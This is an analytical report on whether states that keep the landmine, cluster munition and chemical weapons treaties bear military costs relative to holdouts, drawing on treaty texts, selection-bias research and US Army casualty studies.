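# Do states that keep weapons treaties lose ground to those that do not?

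## What do the three treaties ban, and who stayed out?

Each of the three treaties commits its members to give up a whole class of weapon. The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans shells, rockets and bombs that open in the air and scatter many small explosive charges, called submunitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans poison gas and other toxic chemicals used as weapons. The treaties opened for signature between 1993 and 2008, and more than half of the world's states have joined each one.

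These treaties bind only the states that join them. A state that has joined, called a State party, must obey the ban in war as well as in peace, whatever weapons its enemy uses. A state that never accepted the ban, called a holdout, may go on making, storing and using the weapon. This has long raised the worry that states that comply with arms control treaties lose ground to states that never joined or that joined and cheated. How serious the problem is depends partly on the terms of each treaty, because the treaties leave quite different things legal and have different rules for withdrawal.

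### Anti-personnel mines

In the mid-1990s states were negotiating limits on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an older UN treaty, but those talks needed every state's agreement, and the states that used mines most would not give it. As Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference in Ottawa in October 1996 by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. Avoiding the consensus rule made this speed possible, but it also meant that nobody had to win over Russia, China or the United States, and none of them joined.

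Article 1 of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, as published by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), commits each State party "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. States parties also may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, or help anyone else to do so. Each party has four years to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its minefields, though the other parties can extend the clearance deadline by up to ten years at a time. No state may join with reservations, so none can exempt itself from individual clauses.

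The Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine as anti-personnel if a person's presence, proximity or contact sets it off. Anti-vehicle mines stay legal, even those with an anti-handling device, which fires when somebody tries to lift or tamper with the mine. Charges that a soldier fires by remote control are also legal, such as the claymore, which sprays fragments in one direction. A claymore rigged to a tripwire is illegal, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its *Frequently asked questions*. A State party can therefore still lay a minefield against tanks and cover it with infantry, artillery and drones. The ban also covers anti-personnel mines that destroy themselves after a set time. Article 3 lets states keep live mines for training deminers, up to the minimum "absolutely necessary". The ICRC counts 61 States parties that keep some, and lists excessive numbers among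 the treaty's problems.

The Mine Ban Treaty has no inspectorate. Each State party reports on itself by 30 April every year, listing its stocks, its mined areas and its progress in destroying the mines in both. If another State party suspects a breach, it can send a Request for Clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the suspected state has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the matter to a meeting of the States parties, which can vote to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. The mission must give at least 72 hours' notice and may stay up to 14 days, with no more than 7 at any one site. After it reports, the meeting can request that the state fix any problems by a deadline. The treaty sets no penalties, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines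 for destroying stockpiles, and neither had finished by 2021.

Article 20 lets any State party withdraw. The state must notify the other States parties, the Secretary-General and the Security Council and explain its reasons in full, but nobody rules on whether the reasons are good enough. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice, unless the state is fighting an armed conflict at that point, in which case it remains a State party until the conflict ends. Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 and was out on 27 December, according to Brussels Signal (2025).

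A state that is at war when its notice period ends cannot leave the Mine Ban Treaty until the war is over. If it gives notice in peacetime and is invaded in the fifth month, it must fight the entire war under the ban. A government that thinks it might want mines therefore has to give notice well before it needs them. The five European states that left in 2025 and 2026 were all at peace. Ukraine was at war and tried to "suspend" the treaty instead, which the other members declared unlawful, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Lebanon acceded on 1 May 2026, according to the depositary notice, United Nations' *Lebanon* (2026), amid what Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) describes as "unrelenting fighting". Under Article 20, a state that joins during a war cannot leave until that war is over.

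### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter submunitions over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie in fields for years, acting much like mines. The campaign against cluster munitions copied the Ottawa method. A conference in Dublin adopted the treaty on 30 May 2008, states signed it in Oslo that December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

The core ban in the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) repeats the Ottawa wording almost exactly, but the definition is more complicated. Article 2 defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions that dispense smoke or flares and those used solely for air defence. It also excludes any munition that meets five conditions: it holds fewer than ten submunitions, each weighs more than four kilograms, each can detect and engage a single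 target, and each has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and a self-deactivating feature. Armies can therefore keep guided artillery shells that carry about two tank-hunting charges, but must give up the older kind that scatters dozens or hundreds of unguided ones. States parties get eight years to destroy their stocks, twice the Ottawa allowance, and ten years to clear contaminated land.

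Compliance checks are weaker than for mines. The treaty keeps the annual self-report and the 28-day request for clarification but has no fact-finding missions. A meeting of States parties can suggest ways to resolve a complaint, and two states in dispute can agree to go to the International Court of Justice. The exit rule matches Ottawa's, including the bar on leaving during an armed conflict. Only Lithuania has withdrawn, effective 6 March 2025.

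Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which has no counterpart in the Ottawa Convention, lets a State party join military operations with a state that has not joined and may use cluster munitions, provided the State party does not use, stockpile or transfer them. According to exl.pages.dev's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, the clause responded to American lobbying and to concerns from Australian, Canadian, Japanese and British diplomats. A NATO member that has given up the weapon can thus still fight alongside American units that have not. If those units take part, they may make up for some of any military capability the member lost.

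### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. States parties must also destroy the weapons they hold, any they abandoned on another State party's territory, and their chemical weapons factories.

Chemical weapons are harder to define than mines because many of the same chemicals have ordinary uses. The treaty therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. They stay legal for industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against gas attack, and law enforcement, which includes riot control at home. Armies may not use riot control agents as a method of warfare. The treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, or schedules, to guide inspections. India's National Authority for the Chemical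 Weapons Convention's *Fundamental Provisions* gives the criteria as toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare, and commercial utility.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only one of the three treaties with professional inspectors. A new State party must declare its weapons and facilities within 30 days, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, then checks the declarations. The treaty summary on PacLII, a legal database, describes routine inspections of declared sites and challenge inspections at short notice. Routine inspections also cover civilian chemical plants, which private firms must open to inspectors. Under Article XII, member states can restrict the rights and privileges of a state that breaches the treaty, impose penalties, and take grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

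Leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention takes 90 days' notice, half the Ottawa period. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must state what those events are. That seems stricter than Ottawa's requirement, but the withdrawing state decides for itself whether the condition is met. The article also does not forbid leaving during a war, so on paper a State party under attack could drop the chemical ban in three months, while the mine ban would bind it until the war ended.

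### Who is in and who is out

The Ottawa Convention has 162 States parties, according to the treaty's membership page (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, *Universalization*). Another 30 states have never joined, and five have left. These figures are consistent with *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025), which listed 166 members and 31 holdouts before the five departures and Lebanon's arrival. The most important holdouts are China, India, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which may together hold tens of millions of anti-personnel mines.

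The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the fewest members of the three treaties. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), a disability and aid charity, counted 112 States parties in September 2026, plus 12 states that have signed without ratifying, the step that makes a treaty binding. According to exl.pages.dev, the campaigners' annual Cluster Munition Monitor listed 16 producers in 2022 that had refused to sign: the United States, Brazil, Russia, Poland, Romania, Greece, Turkey, Israel, Iran, Egypt, China, India, Pakistan, Singapore, North Korea and South Korea. Some of them supply one another. The Monitor's 2026 edition (Handicap International, *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings*, 2026) reports that Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions for the United States, and cites signs that North Korea has shipped them to Russia.

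Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 States parties according to the Arms Control Association's membership list. Israel has signed but not ratified it, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. OPCW (2025) notes that Israel still sends observers to the annual conference. North Korea did not formally respond to the organisation's approaches.

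The large military powers thus accepted the treaty with intrusive inspections and refused the two that rely mainly on self-reporting. This is evidence against the idea that weak verification keeps them out. A simpler explanation is that they had less use for gas than for mines and cluster shells.

### Keepers, holdouts, cheaters and leavers

To ask whether keeping a treaty costs anything, one has to know which states kept it. Keepers are States parties that comply. Holdouts never joined. Cheaters are States parties that break the treaty, secretly or openly, while remaining in it. Leavers have withdrawn by the lawful procedure. The label attaches to a state's position under one treaty, and the same state can hold several:

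| State | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | keeper | keeper | keeper |
| China, India, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, United States | holdout | holdout | State party |
| Egypt, Israel, North Korea | holdout | holdout | holdout |
| Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Poland | leaver | holdout | State party |
| Lithuania | leaver | leaver | State party |
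| Ukraine | cheater | holdout | State party |

"State party" in the last column leaves open whether each of those states has complied.

Ukraine is still a party to the mine treaty, and in its annual clearance survey, *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025), the monitoring project Mine Action Review calls Ukraine's use of mines a grave breach. The word "cheater" doesn't quite fit, though, because Ukraine announced what it was doing and was fighting an invader that had never joined. Syria is a more familiar type of cheater, having joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and gone on using chemical weapons. Other cases rest on accusation alone. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow State party, of laying new mines, which Cambodia denied.

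Compliance also varies among the states that keep the treaties. The ICRC finds that 46 Ottawa members have yet to report adequate national laws against mines and 35 still have land to clear. Falling behind on demining is very different from laying new minefields, and it gives a state no military advantage.

The states that stayed out vary even more. Russia and Myanmar have used anti-personnel mines extensively in their current wars. The United States has stayed outside since 1997, arguing that it needs mines in Korea. But according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it produced no new ones and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Comparing members with non-members therefore groups armies that use mines heavily with armies that behave almost as if they had signed.

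### The dispute

Critics say that these treaties disarm only the law-abiding. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made this argument in 2010, when the Obama administration was considering whether to join the Ottawa Convention. It said the treaty "mistakes moral fervor for verifiable commitments" and relies on responsible states reducing their own security in the hope that irresponsible ones will follow. It also argued that anti-personnel mines had no proven substitute, citing NATO and American studies that predicted heavier losses without them. It preferred a 1996 protocol, which the United States had ratified, that regulates mines instead of banning them. Under the protocol, every anti-personnel mine must contain at least eight grams of iron so that detectors can find it, and 90 per cent of those scattered by artillery or aircraft must destroy themselves within 30 days.

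Supporters of the treaties answer that the weapons were never worth their harm. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and Global Rift, citing Landmine Monitor 2026, puts the civilian share at 84 per cent or more. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) calls cluster munitions indiscriminate for similar reasons. The ICRC disputes the military value of mines, arguing that they endanger the army that lays them, that modern equipment can breach them quickly, and that sensors paired with drones can do the job better.

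The two sides are partly answering different questions. The casualty figures show that the weapons do great harm to civilians, but not that an army can do without them. Heritage did not really deny the harm; it wanted mines that expire. The ICRC says many forces have adapted successfully but offers no figures, whereas the critics at least had simulations, though their value is uncertain. The critics' complaint about verification applies well to the mine and cluster treaties but poorly to the chemical treaty, though Syria shows that inspectors do not stop a determined government.

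Supporters also claim that the stigma a ban creates changes the behaviour of states that never join. If so, states that keep the mine ban face fewer mines than one would expect from the membership list. American restraint is the best evidence for this claim. But that restraint was national policy, which the next administration could change, and on 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines.

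## How can the cost of keeping a treaty be measured?

A state that keeps a weapons treaty while its enemy ignores it may lose more soldiers, ground or money than it otherwise would. The unilateral cost of the treaty equals the losses a side suffers when it alone gives up the weapon, minus the losses it would suffer if neither side did. Only one of those situations can happen in any given war, so measuring the cost requires estimating the other.

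### The cases to compare

Suppose a state fights the same war under three different sets of rules, with these invented results:

| Rules | Our side | Opponent | Our casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | uses mines | uses mines | 1,000 |
| A ban only we observe | no mines | uses mines | 1,100 |
| A ban both observe | no mines | no mines | 900 |

The unilateral cost here is 100 casualties, or 10 per cent, because the state would have 1,100 casualties if it alone gave up mines and 1,000 if it stayed out of the treaty. A critic could make the cost look twice as large by comparing the 1,100 with the 900 expected if both sides gave up mines, but the state could not have had 900 by staying out. The treaty saves 100 casualties only if the opponent gives up mines too, so a supporter would be wrong to credit it with that saving when the opponent keeps them.

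Casualties may not be lowest when both sides observe a ban. Mines mostly help whoever is holding ground, so a small state that expects an invasion might lose more people if neither army has mines than if both do. Such a state might therefore be worse off under the treaty even if its enemy joined. In the fourth case, which a state that cheats hopes for, only the opponent observes the ban.

The table assumes that our joining does not affect the opponent. If stigma restrains holdouts, as the treaties' supporters claim, joining moves a state some way towards the 900. Russia's heavy use of mines in Ukraine suggests that this effect is weak in the wars where it would matter most.

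The 1,100 also depends on how the army adapts to losing its mines. Substitution, or doing the banned weapon's job with legal alternatives, takes time and money. An army can buy sensors and drones and retrain its units if it has ten years' warning, but not if it loses its mines overnight. A study that removes the mines and changes nothing else therefore measures something close to the highest cost the army could face.

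### Where a cost would show up

Casualties alone are an incomplete measure, because commanders can give up territory to avoid them. A general without mines can hold the same line and lose more soldiers, or pull back and keep casualties the same. Counting only the dead and wounded would miss the lost territory in the second case.

Money is easier to count than casualties, and a state starts spending it in peacetime. A State party that replaces its mines with something equally effective may never suffer extra casualties, but it could have spent the money on artillery shells.

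The loss of deterrence is the hardest to measure, because the harm is a war that might not otherwise have happened. If the chance of invasion is 1 per cent a year and an invasion would cause 100,000 casualties, the expected loss is 1,000 casualties a year. If giving up mines raises the chance of invasion to 1.1 per cent, the expected loss rises to 1,100, the same 10 per cent as in the table. Nobody could detect a change that small from the historical record, and a state that is never invaded has no invasion casualties even if the treaty raised its risk.

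Claims about military value often lack a comparison. A note from Policy Exchange, a British think tank, cited an estimate that Ukraine had inflicted more than 300,000 casualties with cluster munitions since July 2023. A Substack essay, *Withdrawal symptoms*, objects that the estimate comes with no explanation of its method and leaves out every other possible cause. Even an accurate count would not give the unilateral cost, because without cluster munitions Ukraine's gunners would have fired whatever other shells they had and caused casualties with those. The useful number is the difference between the two totals. The claim that states have given up a weapon and come to no harm also needs a comparison, since most of those states have not fought a war in which the weapon would have mattered.

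### Why the members are a misleading sample

A selection effect complicates the natural comparison, which is whether States parties did worse than holdouts. States choose whether to join, and they tend to join the treaties that burden them least.

States that join the treaties on mines and cluster munitions probably differ from those that don't. Karlas (2023) argues in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* that democracies and countries in regions where most states have ratified tend to join, while an insecure environment delays or prevents joining. He also notes that many of the states outside these treaties own the weapons.

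A made-up example shows how much this can distort the result. Imagine 100 states and a weapon that is worthless to 70 of them. The other 30 would suffer 10 per cent more casualties if they gave it up while their enemies kept it. A treaty bans the weapon, and 68 of the 70 join, but only 2 of the 30.

| | States parties | Holdouts | All 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with no use for the weapon | 68 | 2 | 70 |
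| States that need the weapon | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Average extra casualties from giving it up | 0.3% | 9.3% | 3% |

The members' average loss is 2 × 10 per cent divided by 70, or about 0.3 per cent. If every state had joined, the average would have been 30 × 10 per cent divided by 100, or 3 per cent. A researcher who studied only the members would correctly report that they had lost almost nothing on average, but she would be wrong by a factor of about thirty if she told the holdouts to expect the same. A critic would be equally wrong to cite the 9.3 per cent that the holdouts would lose by joining as proof that the treaty was crippling its members. The members' average also hides the two members that do lose 10 per cent.

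Comparing raw casualties is even worse. Suppose that the states with no use for the weapon face mild threats and lose 1,000 soldiers each in a typical war. The 30 that need it face dangerous neighbours and lose 3,000 each with the weapon, while the two of them that joined the treaty lose 3,300 each without it. Members then average about 1,070 casualties and holdouts about 2,870. The treaty's only effect is to add 300 casualties for each of those two members, yet the comparison makes it seem to protect its members.

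Withdrawals make the sample more misleading. If the two exposed members leave, the average cost to the remaining 68 falls to zero, though the weapon is as useful as before. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states border Russia, so they were among the Ottawa Convention members most likely to bear a cost. Now that they have left, the record of the remaining members will be an even poorer guide to what the ban would cost a threatened state.

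### Which treaties get written

States also choose what goes into a treaty. In the early 1990s the managerial school, a group of lawyers and political scientists, found that states mostly obey their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

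They explained the problem with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds about the same number in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

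Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating this from the situation when states signed, or from the trend in the years before, and admit that both methods are crude. In a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent, they show that deeper treaties are harder to sustain. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods can sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

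By this standard, most of the American arms control treaties signed after 1945 were shallow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what each superpower already had or was building. The second, according to Downs and colleagues, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The cuts agreed around the end of the Cold War look much deeper, but they hesitate to count them, because the comparison is with what the Soviet Union would have done without a treaty, and the Soviet Union was collapsing. They treat the naval agreement of the 1920s as the most ambitious treaty, and it was also the one with the most cheating.

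The same difficulty affects the mine ban. In 1997 most European governments did not expect to be invaded, so the treaty was shallow for them: they gave up a weapon they had little plan to use. It became deeper for some of them once Russia was at war nearby, though its text had not changed. A cost estimate from the late 1990s would be a poor guide to the cost now.

### Can statistics correct for it?

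The best-known attempt to separate a treaty's effect from the selection effect concerns currency rules, not weapons. Article VIII of the treaty behind the International Monetary Fund (IMF) commits countries to letting people exchange money freely for ordinary international payments. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted this rule restricted such payments in about 26 per cent of yearly observations, compared with about 76 per cent for countries that had not. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons took account of economic differences between the two groups and still found that accepting the rule made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

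*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) reanalyses Simmons's data and argues that much of this effect came from the kind of country that signs. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Those who take it already differed from the others, so a doctor learns little by comparing their health afterwards. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before signing. The IMF also encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

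Von Stein's statistical model has one equation for whether a country signs, one for how signatories behave and one for how non-signatories do. It allows unmeasured influences on signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, to affect later behaviour too. She concluded that selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that the standard method finds. The remaining effect was a reduction of 13 percentage points in a country's first year without restrictions, and almost nothing after that.

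Simmons and Hopkins (2005) objected in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. Those that mean to comply are the ones that sign, but they still try harder to comply after signing when they are tempted not to. A country that improves its behaviour before signing may also be doing so because of the treaty.

They also found that von Stein's model included a variable that switched on only after a country had signed, so it predicted signing almost perfectly and made the estimates unreliable. When they ran her model without the correction for selection, the first-year effect was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 with the correction. Most of the gap between her results and the earlier ones came from other choices, mainly how each model handled the passage of time.

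Their own method was matching, which pairs each country that signed with a similar one that did not. For 66 cases of signing, they searched for matches among 1,634 six-year stretches in which a country had not signed. Most of these stretches were useless for comparison because their average estimated chance of signing was 2 per cent, against 43 per cent for the countries that signed. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 cases. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

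Simmons and Hopkins seem to have the stronger statistical argument, but their interval is wide enough to include von Stein's 13 points. Matching also accounts only for things that researchers have measured. Simmons and Hopkins used a country's openness to foreign capital, its membership of the world trade system and its level of democracy as stand-ins for political will, and they accept that something they did not measure could still affect the results.

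This argument is about behaviour, but it bears on how much states lose by keeping a weapons treaty. If a treaty mostly screens, its members would have gone without the weapon anyway, so they lose little by keeping it. If it constrains them, they have given up a weapon they would sometimes have used. Even then, they may not have lost anything on the battlefield, since armies sometimes use weapons that do them little good.

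Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in a 2016 study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They used each government's record on other agreements to estimate its general willingness to accept treaties, and accounted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This removes part of the problem, because signing one more treaty reveals little about a government that signs everything. But a government's general willingness to accept treaties doesn't show whether it needs nuclear weapons, and a state that usually joins treaties can still refuse one that would leave it exposed.

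Researchers disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed, 6 linked it to less proliferation and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examines whether statistics can determine the treaty's effect.

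No statistical study appears to link membership in the mine ban to battlefield results. Karlas examines which states join and how quickly, not how they fare afterwards. A study of results would be hard to do well because few States parties have fought a large war against another army since the ban took effect, and Ukraine, the most important exception, has been using mines. The effects of the chemical weapons treaty would be even harder to study, because only four states remain outside it, too few to compare with members.

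A simulation avoids the selection effect because it can run the same battle twice with the same army, once with the weapon and once without it. But the result depends on what the modellers assume about the enemy, the terrain and whatever replaces the weapon.

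## What did military studies expect a landmine ban to cost?

American analysts simulated battles with and without anti-personnel mines before the Ottawa Convention existed, but few of the results are public. *United States Army Operations Under the Ottawa Convention* (Jones 1999), a master's thesis by a US Army major at the Army's staff college, examines whether obeying the treaty would make the Army vulnerable, assuming that its enemies kept their mines. Jones found very few studies of how a ban would affect an army, partly because the military had classified most of the detailed ones. Outsiders know some of the studies mainly through his summaries.

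### Battles on a computer

*The Military Utility of Landmines* (Biddle 1994) used a computer model called Janus to simulate battles between two forces. Biddle worked on it with Julia Klare and Jaeson Rosenfeld at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. According to Jones, they set a US force against an opponent in six situations. In one, neither side had any mines; in some, only the opponent did; and in one, neither side had anti-personnel mines. The team was mainly interested in anti-tank mines, which turned out to matter. Removing anti-personnel mines from both sides raised US losses only modestly, and the team concluded that these mines had no significant value on the battlefield. Jones gives no exact figure for the rise, but he thinks it fits the 3 per cent he found elsewhere.

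The simulation removed anti-personnel mines from both forces and therefore did not measure the effect of the US giving them up alone. A US force that did so would still have faced the enemy's mines, so its losses should have risen by at least as much as in the simulation, and probably more.

Jones's main objection is that soldiers in Janus feel no fear. They cross a minefield at full speed if ordered to, which real soldiers often won't do. At Anzio in 1944, the British 1st Division would not leave the beach until engineers had cleared lanes through the mines. Soldiers may fear mines more than the casualty figures justify. In the Korean War, mines caused 1.65 per cent of American deaths and 3.32 per cent of wounds, yet a writer in the *Marine Corps Gazette* claimed in 1952 that they were probably the commun

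 weapon most effective at producing casualties.

Janus did not model fear, so it left out much of what a defender gains from a minefield. If the simulated US force was defending, losing its mines would have hurt it more than Janus showed. If it was attacking, fear of enemy mines would have slowed it, and a ban that both sides observed would have helped it.

The team also tried replacing mines with other weapons. Jones reports that extra Bradleys, armoured vehicles that carry infantry and a cannon, could make up for the lost anti-personnel mines, but that their number had to grow "by a factor of 150 to 350 percent", depending on the terrain. An army that expected to lose a few per cent more soldiers would not buy that many vehicles, so the Bradley figure may apply instead to the anti-tank mines on which the study concentrated.

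### Three per cent

The 3 per cent figure comes from the Dupuy Institute, a small research organisation in Virginia that estimates casualties from the records of past battles. Its president, Christopher Lawrence, describes the study in the institute's *Mark Perry (and Landmine Restrictions)* (2021). In 1996 Lieutenant General Wesley Clark hired the institute to advise the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, on how to respond to the proposed ban. The institute had eight days and about $30,000 for the work.

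The institute modelled a Korean-type battle and also used historical examples. It estimated that the US would suffer 3 per cent more casualties if it gave up anti-personnel mines and its opponent did not. The increase might be smaller in a fast-moving war like the 1991 Gulf War. If everybody gave up the mines, US casualties would fall by 2 to 5 per cent, because the US usually attacks and mines favour the defender. That reduction would disappear if the US were defending. In a guerrilla war the reduction might reach 20 per cent, though the institute doubted that guerrillas would obey a ban. Better equipment for clearing enemy mines could offset much of the increase in casualties if the US gave up mines alone.

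The institute warned the Joint Chiefs that a "really good answer might deserve 3 months or more". Its estimate of 3 per cent came from eight days' work, and the true figure could easily be 1 or 6 per cent.

If these estimates are right, though, the effect of joining the treaty depends heavily on the opponent. Suppose an enemy will use mines if the US stays out but might stop if the US joins. Joining would then raise casualties by 3 per cent if the enemy kept using mines, and lower them by 2 to 5 per cent if it stopped. If the reduction is 5 per cent, joining lowers expected casualties only when the chance of persuading the enemy is above 3 ÷ (3 + 5), or about 38 per cent. If the reduction is 2 per cent, the chance must be above 60 per cent.

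The institute's president at the time, Nick Krawciw, was a retired major general whose vehicle had hit a mine in Vietnam. He thought the risk worth taking. In January 1997 he wrote to General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommending that the US support a total ban. He expected a ban to help American ground forces in the long run if most nations eventually kept it. Shalikashvili replied in February that he agreed the US should support a total ban.

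### Mines behind enemy lines

According to Jones, the institute sent the Joint Chiefs a much gloomier addendum about a month after its report. The report had relied mostly on past wars, in which engineers usually buried mines by hand. By the 1990s the US could scatter them by machine. Two soldiers with a launcher called Volcano could lay a minefield 1,100 metres long and 120 metres deep in about five minutes, or one minute from a helicopter. A platoon needed five hours to lay an equivalent field by hand.

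Aircraft could also drop mines far behind the front, a tactic called interdiction, to trap enemy reinforcements and split an army into parts that the Americans could fight separately. Most of the mines in such a field are meant to stop vehicles, and the anti-personnel mines keep enemy soldiers from removing them by hand. Nobody is close enough to shoot at the soldiers clearing the field, so Jones found no other weapon that would protect it. The institute thought only the US could lay such fields almost instantly at long range, and compared a ban to "both sides banning bombs when only one side has airplanes".

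Jones gives two incompatible figures for the increase in US casualties. He quotes the addendum as warning that failure to exploit these minefields could easily "double or triple" US casualties, an increase of 100 or 200 per cent, and repeats that in his fifth chapter. At the end of the same chapter, and again in his conclusions, he puts the increase at 33 per cent. He doesn't explain the difference beside either figure. The institute more likely wrote "double or triple", because Jones quotes that directly with a page number but paraphrases the 33 per cent without one.

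Neither figure measures what a military would lose by giving up anti-personnel mines. The quotation concerns a failure to use interdiction minefields at all, and a State party to the Ottawa Convention may still drop anti-tank mines behind enemy lines. To equate giving up anti-personnel mines with having no interdiction minefields, the institute had to assume that a field without anti-personnel mines is nearly worthless. Jones himself objected that a pure anti-tank field would still have some effect.

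The Dupuy Institute's later work doesn't support the alarm. Its *Mark Perry* (2021) says the institute went on to write several more mine reports, including one in 2001 for the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, an advocacy group that backed the ban. That report again recommended that the US accept a ban on anti-personnel mines, and it favored extending the ban to the older kind of anti-tank mine. It was less definite about banning scattered anti-tank mines, and suggested that the US might take part only if Russia, China and India joined too.

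The passages on scattered mines in the Dupuy Institute's *More Conclusions on Scatterable Mines* are more cautious than the addendum. According to them, some capability would be lost if these anti-tank mines were banned, "although the degree is not easy to measure". No other weapon could fully replace Gator, an air-dropped system, but its mines had got in the way of both armies in the Gulf War. The client, a veterans' group, had an interest in that conclusion. Lawrence acknowledges this by saying that the institute insisted on complete freedom over its results. The institute had reached a similar view in 1997, before the group became a client.

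### The Joint Chiefs' 22 per cent

Shalikashvili's successor, General Henry Shelton, took a harder line in April 1998. Congress had ordered a one-year halt to American use of anti-personnel mines from February 1999, and required the Pentagon to report on the effects. According to Jones, Shelton and the Secretary of Defense reported that accepting an international ban at that time would put US forces at "unacceptable risk". A ban would make two-thirds of the American mine stock illegal, because most US systems scattered anti-personnel and anti-tank mines together. Congress repealed the halt before it began.

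Shalikashvili and Shelton did not necessarily disagree. Shalikashvili had backed a ban that most countries would eventually keep, and Shelton was describing what would happen if the US gave up its mines straight away.

Shelton's report also contains a figure of 22 per cent, taken from classified studies. In one passage Jones writes that anti-personnel mines "reduce friendly casualties and increase enemy casualties", and that in some situations "this increase" can reach 22 per cent. On that reading the figure is the rise in enemy casualties when the US has mines. A page later Jones calls it a 22 per cent increase in casualties and treats it as a loss to US forces.

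If the 22 per cent refers to enemy casualties, mines would raise them from, say, 1,000 to 1,220. Giving up mines would then lower enemy casualties by 18 per cent, but that doesn't show how many more Americans would be hit. The wording of the first passage suggests that the figure does refer to enemy casualties. On either reading, 22 per cent was the most that Shelton's sources found in some situations, not an average for a war.

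The table below puts the published estimates on a common scale. Each row assumes a war in which the US would suffer 1,000 casualties if both sides kept their mines.

| Source | What the US gives up | US casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Dupuy Institute, main report | Anti-personnel mines, if the enemy gives them up too | 950 to 980 |
| Dupuy Institute, main report | Anti-personnel mines, alone | 1,030 |
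| Shelton, if his figure refers to US casualties | Anti-personnel mines, alone, in the worst situations | up to 1,220 |
| Dupuy Institute addendum, as Jones paraphrases it | Interdiction minefields | 1,330 |
| Dupuy Institute addendum, as Jones quotes it | Interdiction minefields | 2,000 to 3,000 |

Jones concluded that obeying the treaty would make the Army vulnerable because he found no adequate substitute for mines in two cases. One was interdiction, where his evidence was the 33 per cent and the classified studies. The other was nuisance mining, in which a retreating army leaves mines along its route to slow the pursuit, and for which he had no figures. He called the 3 per cent significant but not a vulnerability.

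For most other jobs, such as guarding a camp or protecting a minefield that troops can see and shoot into, he thought that wire, alarms, artillery and claymores fired by remote control would do nearly as well. He also counted booby traps as substitutes, assuming that the treaty allowed them. That is doubtful, because the treaty bans a claymore rigged to a tripwire, and without booby traps the substitutes would be weaker than he thought.

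### Mines in past wars

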